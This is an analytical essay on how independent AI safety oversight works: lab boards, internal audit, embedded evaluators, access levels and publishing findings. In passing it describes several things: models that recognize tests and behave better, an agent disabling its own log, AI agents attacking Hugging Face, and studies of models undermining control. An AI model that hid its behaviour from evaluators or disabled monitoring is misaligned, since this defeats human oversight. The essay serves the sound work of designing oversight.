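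A lab can give board members other reasons to stay quiet, often without meaning to. If management has a say in reappointments, members who get along with it are more likely to keep their seats. They may also hear about problems sooner, while a member who caused trouble last time may get a 200-page document the night before the meeting. A seat on the safety board of a famous company also brings prestige. Members can work out for themselves what would put these benefits at risk, without anyone proposing a deal.

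Even a board member who cares only about safety may keep quiet to save influence for a more important dispute later. Suppose a board finds a moderate flaw that would do 10 units of harm. If it objects, it has a 50% chance of getting the flaw fixed and, separately, a 50% chance of losing all influence with managers. There is a 20% chance that a later model will have a serious flaw that would do 100 units of harm, and a board that still has influence would have a 60% chance of preventing that harm. Objecting to the moderate flaw prevents 11 units of expected harm, 5 from that flaw and 6 from the serious one, while keeping quiet prevents 12.

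On these numbers, the board should keep quiet. But managers may stop taking the board seriously if it never objects. If silence lowers the chance of stopping the serious flaw from 60% to 50%, keeping quiet prevents only 10 units of harm, and objecting is better. A board that overlooks this effect could keep saving its influence for a later release and never use it.

### The terms of a seat

A lab normally picks a board's first members. Schuett and colleagues think the board will be more independent if it then fills its own vacancies, since a company that fills them can change the board's direction over time. They would let a member be removed only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision.

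The shorter their terms, the more often board members have to worry about reappointment. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, so someone who stays the full nine years faces reappointment twice. With one-year terms, they would face it eight times. Short terms are most harmful when the company has a say in renewing them. If fellow members decide, the pressure comes from colleagues instead.

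*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) takes the US Federal Reserve as a model. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause, so no single president can easily replace them all. Board members who served a single long term with no renewal would not have to worry about reappointment, but the board would keep poor members for longer.

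Giving a board binding powers makes its reports more useful, but it also gives the lab more to gain from the board's silence. A lab that can ignore an adviser's objection loses little when one is raised. If the objection would halt a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, managers have a much stronger reason to win members over or replace them. A lab that grants a veto but keeps the right to dismiss members could therefore end up with a more timid board than it had before. Binding powers work better when members are protected from removal, and a veto without that protection may do harm.

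Schuett and colleagues explain that a board set up as a separate legal entity can bind a company by contract, which is very hard for a board made up of the company's own employees. But the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract, so a lab that expects to earn more from a release than it would pay in damages could go ahead anyway.

An easier measure is to require management to answer the board in writing. If a model later causes harm, the exchange shows who knew about the problem and when, which makes it riskier for managers to ignore a warning and for board members not to give one. The record helps meet the earlier condition for candour, because it makes a suppressed problem more likely to come to light.

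Members also need someone to escalate to when management doesn't listen, and the voting rules affect whether they do. Suppose each member of a four-person committee would independently be willing to escalate a serious problem with a probability of 60%. The committee would escalate about 48% of the time if three votes are needed, and about 97% of the time if any one member can do it alone. Real members influence one another, so the gap would probably be smaller. Letting members escalate alone can also produce more false alarms, which are tolerable if escalation only brings in someone else to check but harmful if it stops a release.

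The board's objection may achieve nothing if it goes to the chief executive who wants the release, while one that goes to the full board of directors or a regulator reaches people with the power to act. Schuett and colleagues add that a board which can meet only when the company calls it can't respond properly to an emergency.

Board members who have no right to speak publicly can still resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned publicly after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resignation attracts attention, but each member can do it only once, and the board is likely to lose the people most willing to object. Axon later set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. A right to publish dissents would let members object publicly without giving up their seats.

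### Internal audit

A company's internal audit team checks whether its risk management works and reports directly to the board of directors. The head of risk tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. In Schuett's example, researchers evaluate the models they are building and have a reason to play down worrying results. Internal auditors could attend the discussions of those results and challenge the interpretation.

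Internal auditors would give a board that answers to the lab a source of information that doesn't depend on the executives. But they are also supervisors in Tirole's sense, with careers inside the company. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that staying independent is a constant struggle. He recommends using outside auditors as well.

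A company can also hire outsiders to do the internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares an in-house team, a fully outsourced one and a mix of the two. Outsourcing reduces doubts about independence but spreads sensitive technical information more widely. The paper favours an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, partly because this lets the company give different people different levels of access.

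They also compare what the auditors might examine. Tests of a model itself give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date quickly and can delay a release. Reviews of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer. A review might check whether a safety committee received the test results before the company set a launch date. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks on AI developers cover such questions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring their boards that risk management is adequate, but lets them decide who.

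The main drawback is delay. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a five-week review would take up about a third of it.

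An ethics board can also weaken a lab's existing checks. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it, which would be especially harmful if the board has time only for a quick look.

### Five boards

The best-known boards have quite different powers, and each has a different weak point.

| Body | Strongest formal power | Main limit |
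|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta | Its policy recommendations don't |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It can halt a release | It relies heavily on management for information |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The directors it appointed hold a majority on the company's board | It acts through those directors, and shareholders can override it |
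| Google's 2019 advisory council | Advice | Google closed it after a week |
| Board committees under the White House accord | They are to ensure that companies fix identified problems | The accord is voluntary and doesn't mention a power to halt a release |

Meta did the most to protect a board's funding. It put several years of money in advance into a trust, which funds the company that contracts with the board's members, so managers can't cut the budget right after an unwelcome decision. The separation isn't complete, because Meta appointed the trustees.

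*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That rate is hard to interpret because "in part" could cover very small changes, and a board that wants a good record can recommend things the company was likely to do anyway.

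Meta may also have accepted binding decisions because restoring a post has almost no effect on its profits. Halting a new model, by contrast, could cost an AI developer a great deal. Meta's compliance is therefore good evidence that a company will obey an independent body when little money is at stake, but much weaker evidence that it would do so over a model release. Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should copy several of the board's features, including irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published reasons. As members of the board, they have an interest in its reputation, though they concede that it is far from perfect.

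OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that formal power isn't enough for a board to hold a lab's leaders to account. A nonprofit board controlled the company, under a structure meant to shield it from pressure for profit. In November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, and new directors eventually replaced those who had dismissed him. The old directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information, although Schuett cautions that many details aren't public. They had the authority to dismiss him, but apparently lacked the information to oversee him and the support to make his dismissal last.

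In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee of the board. The Decoder reports that senior managers would brief the committee on major releases and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release. Caputo found that the board might not learn of a risk if the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews evidence of dangerous capabilities, decided the risk wasn't real and recommended doing nothing. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board. Caputo proposes that the board ratify the group's members, that the members be protected from removal, and that a separate fund pay for their work.

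The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a chance to act for the public when OpenAI restructured in 2025. They negotiated conditions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring, which made them the nearest equivalent to the principal in Tirole's model. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit rather than the company, and has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, adds that the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

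The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. This makes the chair more independent but means the chair has no vote on the company's board. The attorneys general partly made up for this by securing access for the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who can observe all the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about AI safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). But this access won't reveal anything that executives keep from the directors.

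California also receives the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, along with any important amendments. OpenAI therefore can't quietly weaken the committee's powers, although the attorney general wouldn't learn from these notices that the committee had found a dangerous model. Another condition requires the company's directors to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the company's original proposal.

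Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Yoshino and Lemos report that directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of Anthropic's board. This power is considerable but mostly works slowly. Trustees who object to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, perhaps within a few weeks and with less information than the directors have. The trust may be better suited to correcting a company that has drifted from its mission over several years.

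Outsiders can't tell exactly how secure the trust is. Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders keep "little-understood powers" to override its decisions. Trustees may act more cautiously if they expect shareholders to use those powers, even if shareholders never use them.

Google's council offers little evidence about how members respond to incentives, because it never had time to do any work. Google announced eight outside members in 2019 and planned four meetings a year, with a published summary of the discussions. Employees petitioned against two members, one member resigned in protest, and Google shut the council down after a week. The episode shows that a lab can abolish an advisory board at will, and that employees can have more influence over a lab than its formal advisers.

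The White House accord of September 2026 would have six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, each designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" for oversight, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each committee will receive reports from the teams that run the safety controls and from internal and external auditors, so it should have several sources to compare. This is better than relying on a group that the chief executive appoints.

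The clause that creates these committees doesn't define "independent" or require them to tell anyone outside the company what they find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no single testing method or common government-appointed auditor, so the quality of the reports could vary a lot between companies.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have their committees meet by 31 January 2027. At a company with no such committee yet, managers may choose the auditor before the committee first meets. Unless the committee then takes over the decision about renewal, it would rely on an auditor that hopes to be rehired by the managers it audits.

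### The advantage of being close

Boards that work closely with management can act earlier than outsiders. They may learn about a flaw while the model is still in training, when fixing it doesn't mean withdrawing a product or breaking a promise to customers. Managers may also be more willing to share a tentative concern with a board that will keep it confidential. Schuett and colleagues accept that internal boards have easier access to information and a better understanding of how the company works.

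Many dangers also arise before a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running models that OpenAI was still testing. Gomez and colleagues observe that existing external checks largely do not cover developers' internal use of unreleased models. A board inside the company could ask about such tests before they begin, but not if it meets only to approve releases.

Insiders will sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope, as its head of safety systems explained in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. No outside evaluator had the power to force that decision. But the case is weak evidence for lab-facing boards, because CBS News doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee playing any part. OpenAI was also under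 intense public scrutiny after the attack, which made it easier than usual to be cautious.

Early private advice works best when managers know the board can halt the release or take the matter to a regulator, because fixing the flaw straight away is then easier. A board without such powers depends on the managers' goodwill, and wanting to preserve that goodwill gives it a reason to keep quiet.

A board that settles problems privately will still look inactive from outside. It could keep a dated log of its objections and management's answers, and send it to a regulator in confidence each year. A regulator that found 30 objections in the log, 26 of them followed by fixes, would have some evidence that the board was doing its job, provided the objections weren't trivial. An empty log after a year of serious incidents would be a reason to question the members.

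## Does independence cost an evaluator access and knowledge?

Independence often reduces an evaluator's access and knowledge, because developers hold most of the evidence and employ many of the people who can interpret it. An evaluator with no ties to a developer has little reason to protect it, but may not know which systems to examine or whom to ask about them.

Most people who know how a leading developer trains its models learned it by working at one. METR's founder came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and AVERI's came from OpenAI. Developers also want evaluators' skills for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its outside assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

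Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude many qualified evaluators. Suppose 200 people in the world could do this work, and 120 of them have worked at one of four developers in the past four years, 30 at each. A rule that excludes all 120 leaves 80 evaluators. A recusal rule, which only stops people from assessing their own former employer, leaves 170 for each developer. The recusal rule would still admit people who want their former employer's rivals to do badly, but that bias is more tolerable if the team also includes people from elsewhere.

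### What each level of access can show

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) partly because the European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. The paper divides access into model access, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but a lack of successes proves much less. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks, an evaluator that runs 300 tasks has a 26% chance of seeing this at least once. It would need about 3,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95%. On a public version of the model, safety filters may also hide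 what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the sample small.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 1% of the time, an evaluator that sees these probabilities can learn this by asking once, while one that sees only answers might have to ask hundreds of times.

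White-box access lets the evaluator examine everything inside the model and train it further. Further training can reveal abilities that don't appear in ordinary tests. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that looking inside a model can help explain its behaviour. An evaluator that knows why a model behaves well can better judge whether it will keep doing so in new situations, although researchers often disagree about what a model's internal activity means.

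Information and time affect what the evaluator can conclude from any of these tests. An evaluator that knows which safeguards were switched on can tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. With more time, it can fix faulty tests and rerun them. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

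Evaluators would miss some dangers even with unlimited access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but it is hard to dispute that a test just before release comes too late to prevent an accident that happened months earlier.

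A finished model may also recognize that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would in real work. During one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator could notice such a change by examining versions saved during training, but not from the final version alone.

Evaluators sometimes need to assess a company as well as its models. For *Frontier Risk Report*, its assessment of several developers in early 2026, METR received the developers' most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the developers used and monitored them. This let METR judge risks across a whole company. But a developer's claims about its staff are harder to check than its claims about its model. An evaluator can test the claim that a model can't write a certain kind of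 program by asking the model to write one. To check whether employees review every serious alarm within an hour, as the developer says, the evaluator needs the records, and preferably a conversation with the employees.

| What the evaluator can examine | What it can establish | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | That the model can do something, or how often it does it in tests | Rare behaviour, hidden abilities, good behaviour put on for a test |
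| Some or all of the model's internals | Abilities and tendencies that answers alone don't reveal | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Saved versions and training records | When a tendency appeared and what may have caused it | Whether staff noticed and what they did |
| Staff, documents and live systems | Whether the company's safeguards work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

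### Needing to be invited back

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still soften a report to keep its access. For this evaluator, V in the condition for candour is the value of seeing the next model, rather than the value of future work. Access can be harder to replace than a fee. A commercial firm that loses a client can look for another that pays as much, but if OpenAI shuts out a non-profit evaluator, no other company can show it OpenAI's unreleased models.

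An evaluator can soften a report without stating anything false. It might drop a line of questioning that annoys the organization it is evaluating, or agree to a scope that leaves out awkward topics, and sincerely believe that either choice is necessary to do useful work.

Some evaluators accept restrictions in return for access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

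Apollo also took part in OpenAI's November programme, although EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. So Apollo was willing to settle for less than it wanted. But it also criticized OpenAI in public while the work was under way, which an evaluator afraid of losing its access would be unlikely to do.

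These cases can't show how common softening is, because they involve only evaluators that a developer agreed to admit. Developers may have refused access to organizations that insisted on stricter terms. The terms are better evidence of the developer's bargaining power than of any evaluator's honesty.

### Working inside the developer

Embedded evaluation aims to give outside evaluators the knowledge an employee would have without making them loyal to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes its benefits, its drawbacks and the choices that developers and evaluators have to make. On-site inspection is already common in banking, nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing.

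METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Evaluators in this pilot and the later one at OpenAI found previously unknown weaknesses in the developers' internal safeguards. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

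Being on site lets an evaluator follow up on surprises. During the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them and requested a more complete set of transcripts. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and spent roughly $400,000 running AI systems to help. They still could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. A team already working at OpenAI might have settled many questions about access before the attack.

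Evaluators can sometimes get deeper access without a greater risk of a leak. A remote evaluator may need passwords or keys that thieves can steal, while a developer can give an on-site evaluator a company computer and a locked room. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators' devices never left the building, and someone accompanied both researchers. Developers that refuse deep access on security grounds should therefore explain why similar precautions wouldn't be enough.

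Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. An evaluator working in a developer's office may overhear trade secrets unrelated to safety, and one that works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas between them. It may also learn things that matter in court. An American federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, a developer that admits evaluators takes a legal risk that its more secretive competitors avoid. The risk is real for OpenAI. ITPro reports that California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general called "loss of control" incidents.

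Charnock and colleagues think careful design can manage these drawbacks. Four of the design choices they discuss greatly affect what an embedded evaluator can find.

**Duration.** An assessment can have a fixed length, a flexible one or no end date. They recommend continuous assessment because developers constantly change their systems. Suppose a fault in a monitoring system lasts two weeks before a routine update removes it, and evaluators visit for three weeks in each 13-week quarter. The fault will overlap with a visit only about 38% of the time, whereas an evaluator who is always there will have a chance to find it.

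Evaluators can come when the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced. A developer that chooses the date can fix problems just before the visit and let them return afterwards. Unannounced checks make this harder, but they are less useful if staff need a week to arrange access. A permanent team could check a different system each week without telling the developer which one was next.

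The paper recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. They should also get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer should share that reason. If evaluators could instead see only what their contract lists, they would have to know about a problem in advance to negotiate access to the evidence.

Evaluators would escalate serious concerns first to a senior employee accountable for the response and then, if unresolved, to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The paper proposes that governments become a further step as the practice matures. Without this route, an evaluator whose host ignores a finding can only drop the matter or complain publicly, and either choice could make later work less effective.

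The paper concludes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. That seems right for finding problems, since the early pilots found some that outside tests had not. The pilots provide little evidence about whether evaluators stay candid over time, because none lasted longer than about three weeks. Evaluators who stay for years will know the company much better, but they will also socialize with the people whose work they criticize, which could make them less candid.

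### Anthropic's agreement and OpenAI's first phase

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October 2026, gives six METR staff access close to an employee's. It excludes some categories of information and separates the work from METR's other projects. The separation should keep Anthropic's secrets from METR staff who assess its competitors, but it also makes it harder for METR to use what it learns at Anthropic in its other work. How much the exclusions matter depends on what Anthropic withholds. Withholding details of how it trains its models could hide a dangerous model, but withholding customers' private data rarely would.

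OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can test saved versions of the model and read monitoring records. It has also agreed in principle to assess OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended.

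Apollo Research has published more about its terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will check whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

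UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, among other materials. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. But the same document can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and Apollo can't judge OpenAI's reason for withholding it without reading it.

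OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reports. Suppose 3 of 60 engineers know about a problem and Apollo can speak to 10. If Apollo picks the 10 at random, it has a 43% chance of reaching at least one who knows. If OpenAI picks, even with good intentions, it may choose senior people who know the official procedure better than the daily practice. An engineer who is nervous about raising a concern is also unlikely to do so once the company knows about the conversation.

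Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. EconoTimes reports that Transluce said its pilot did not offer employee-level access, and quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

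OpenAI says no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Matching an evaluator's access to its task makes sense when the test has a precise question. An evaluator measuring whether training rewards deception doesn't need the sales team's messages. But Altman promised something broader, and an employee's access is useful because employees come across problems nobody asked them to look for. Mowshowitz welcomes a voluntary programme with credible evaluators but says it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He thinks it may well satisfy the weaker pledge in the White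 House accord.

Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI in effect denies this by describing the programme as a first phase that it will build on.

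The employees' concerns don't establish why OpenAI dismissed them, and a company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss someone who also works with evaluators. The dismissals could still reduce access. Evaluators lost a contact who knew the systems and the history of the investigation, and his former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. A developer that wants its staff to speak freely could promise in writing not to punish them for answering an evaluator's questions, and have someone outside management hear complaints.

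### Does closeness make inspectors lenient?

Other industries have placed inspectors close to companies for decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks, including the examiners who worked inside them. Some staff told him that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one said they had seen this deference set in within three weeks of starting the job. This evidence comes from interviews at only one institution, but the staff were describing what they had seen themselves.

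*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers stronger evidence by comparing how federal and state regulators rated the same American banks, which they took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal regulators downgraded banks almost twice as often. State regulators, who are closer to the local economy, were more lenient, and leniency was associated with bad outcomes such as more bank failures. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. Concern for local conditions explained the difference better, so a rule against taking such jobs would have done little to make state examiners stricter.

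Familiarity between an auditor and the people being audited may also affect results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had personally audited before. Some of those factories may have improved because of the earlier visit, so leniency may not explain the whole difference.

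Aircraft certification gives up more independence than embedded evaluation does, because the US aviation regulator delegates some compliance checks to the manufacturer's own employees. These employees know the aircraft far better than most government engineers could. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees in this role said they had experienced undue pressure. Embedded AI evaluators don't work for the developer, so they should be less exposed to such pressure, unless they expect the developer to hire them next.

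Some evidence favours less distance between evaluators and companies. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared companies' financial reports by how long the same firm had audited them. They found that reports were of lower quality in the first two to three years than after four to eight, with no decline after nine. New auditors may have missed things because they didn't yet understand the company. But financial auditors spend only part of each year with a client, so these findings are a poor guide to evaluators who would be with a company all the time.

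These studies suggest that closeness tends to produce leniency, but not that an evaluator learns more by staying away. They also suggest that the leniency comes from sympathy, habit, pressure from a boss and hopes of a job, so a remedy that deals with one of these may leave the others in place.

### Keeping an evaluator close and candid

Rotation, which replaces evaluators after a set period, limits friendship and habit but loses experience. If a new evaluator needs three months to learn a developer's systems, each evaluator spends a quarter of their term learning under annual rotation and a twelfth under three-year rotation. Replacing half the team at a time would keep some of that knowledge and bring in people who haven't yet grown used to the company's explanations. But rotation does little to change who holds the power. Gujarat limited how many years in a row an auditor could work at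 the same plant, and its auditors still reported false readings.

A cooling-off period stops an evaluator from joining a developer straight after assessing it. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss such periods as a way to keep a developer's secrets from its competitors, so a complete rule would cover jobs at both the assessed developer and its rivals. That would bar evaluators from most of the best-paid jobs in the field for a year, and some good candidates would turn down the work. Paying people during the waiting period would keep more of them. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

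A ban on owning shares in the developer is easier to justify, because it removes a financial interest without removing any knowledge. But former employees may hold shares in a private company that they can't easily sell. They could instead be recused from work on particular developers. Someone with OpenAI shares, for example, could stay out of assessments of OpenAI, and perhaps of its closest competitors, but still contribute to shared test methods.

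None of these rules changes the developer's control over access, but a law could. American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter and inspect, so they don't need the company to invite them back. Evaluators with a guaranteed right of access also lose less by being strictly independent, because a developer can no longer reward a friendly evaluator by showing it more. Illinois will give auditors a right to necessary materials, but outsiders may not know which files matter, so they would still need experienced colleagues and cooperative staff.

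A law or contract also can't list every document in advance, so the two sides will disagree about what an assessment requires. An arbitrator with technical knowledge could inspect the disputed material in confidence and decide, which is better than leaving the decision to the developer or forcing the evaluator to complain in public. OpenAI's protocols have a section on dispute resolution. Speed would matter as much as fairness. If a developer refuses to hand over logs in the first week of a four-week assessment and the arbitrator takes three weeks to rule, a ruling for the evaluator comes too late for it to use the logs. Extending the assessment and postponing the release by the length of the dispute would leave the developer with nothing to gain from a poorly justified refusal.

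## Does publishing more make the findings better?

Publishing more usually makes an evaluator's findings easier to check, but it doesn't always make them more accurate. An evaluator that has to publish everything may be shown less, hear less from staff or draw more cautious conclusions. In the earlier example with invented numbers, publication was a single quantity, and more freedom to publish meant less access. Real evaluators can publish several different things, some of which cause far less of these problems than others.

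### Terms, method, evidence and conclusion

In the example of the coding agent that switches off its log in 9 of 200 long tasks, the evaluator could publish the terms of the engagement, such as who paid and what the developer could delete. It could publish its method, meaning the tasks and the rule for counting a failure. It could also publish its evidence, which is the transcripts of all 200 runs, or only its conclusion that the agent sometimes disables its log.

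| What the evaluator publishes | What outsiders can check | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Whether the evaluator had the time, access and freedom to find and report a problem | Few secrets, but some embarrassment |
| Method | Whether the test measures the right thing, and whether another team gets the same result | Developers can train models on the published tasks, which spoils the test |
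| Evidence | Whether the conclusion follows | Trade secrets, security weaknesses, frankness from staff |
| Conclusion | Little, until later events confirm or contradict it | The developer's reputation, and perhaps the evaluator's next invitation |

Publishing the terms of a review has the fewest drawbacks, and it helps readers judge everything else that is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that METR's review relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. It adds that Anthropic redacted nothing and that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes. Readers can discount the review accordingly, and competitors learn nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend that evaluators record what they left out of an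 assessment and how those gaps limit the conclusion.

Part of the case for publishing evidence is that the field is young. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Accountants share detailed standards, so investors who see an auditor's signature on a company's accounts know roughly what the auditor checked. But two competent AI evaluators could read the same data and disagree, and outsiders who see only their conclusions can't tell which evaluator reasoned better.

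Evidence is also the riskiest thing to publish. Other people can use transcripts of a successful attack to learn how to carry out their own. Engineers who expect to see their words in a public report may stick to the company's official account. A developer may even avoid looking for risks it would have to disclose. METR acknowledged this drawback in a 2025 proposal, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

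Sharing evidence privately also carries some risk, because any organization that receives it could leak it. METR sorts the information developers give it into six levels of confidentiality. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### When an audience makes experts conform

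Publicity can also change what an expert concludes. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who receives private information, chooses an action and wants to look able. The expert's principal may see the action, its consequences, or both. If the principal sees the consequences, the expert is rewarded for being right. But if the principal sees the action, the expert may be tempted to ignore the private information and do what people expect an able expert to do. The principal then gets worse decisions and finds it harder to identify able experts, because all the experts behave alike.

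A simplified example shows how this could happen in AI evaluation. Suppose 30% of models are dangerous. Half of all evaluators are skilled and always reach the right answer, the other half in effect guess with even odds, and no evaluator knows which kind it is. Skilled evaluators report danger 30% of the time and unskilled ones 50%, so reporting danger makes an evaluator look less skilled. If outsiders expect honest reports, they will put the chance that an evaluator is skilled at 37.5% after it reports danger and about 58% after it reports safety.

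When an evaluator's tests indicate danger, they have a 56% chance of being right. If outsiders never learn the truth, the evaluator still protects its reputation by calling the model safe. If they saw only whether it had been right, and not what it concluded, it would do best to report honestly. If they see its conclusion at once, honest reporting is best for its reputation only when they have at least a 71% chance of learning the truth before they judge the evaluator. Prat found similarly, in a more general model, that showing the expert's action does less harm when the principal is also likely to see the consequences.

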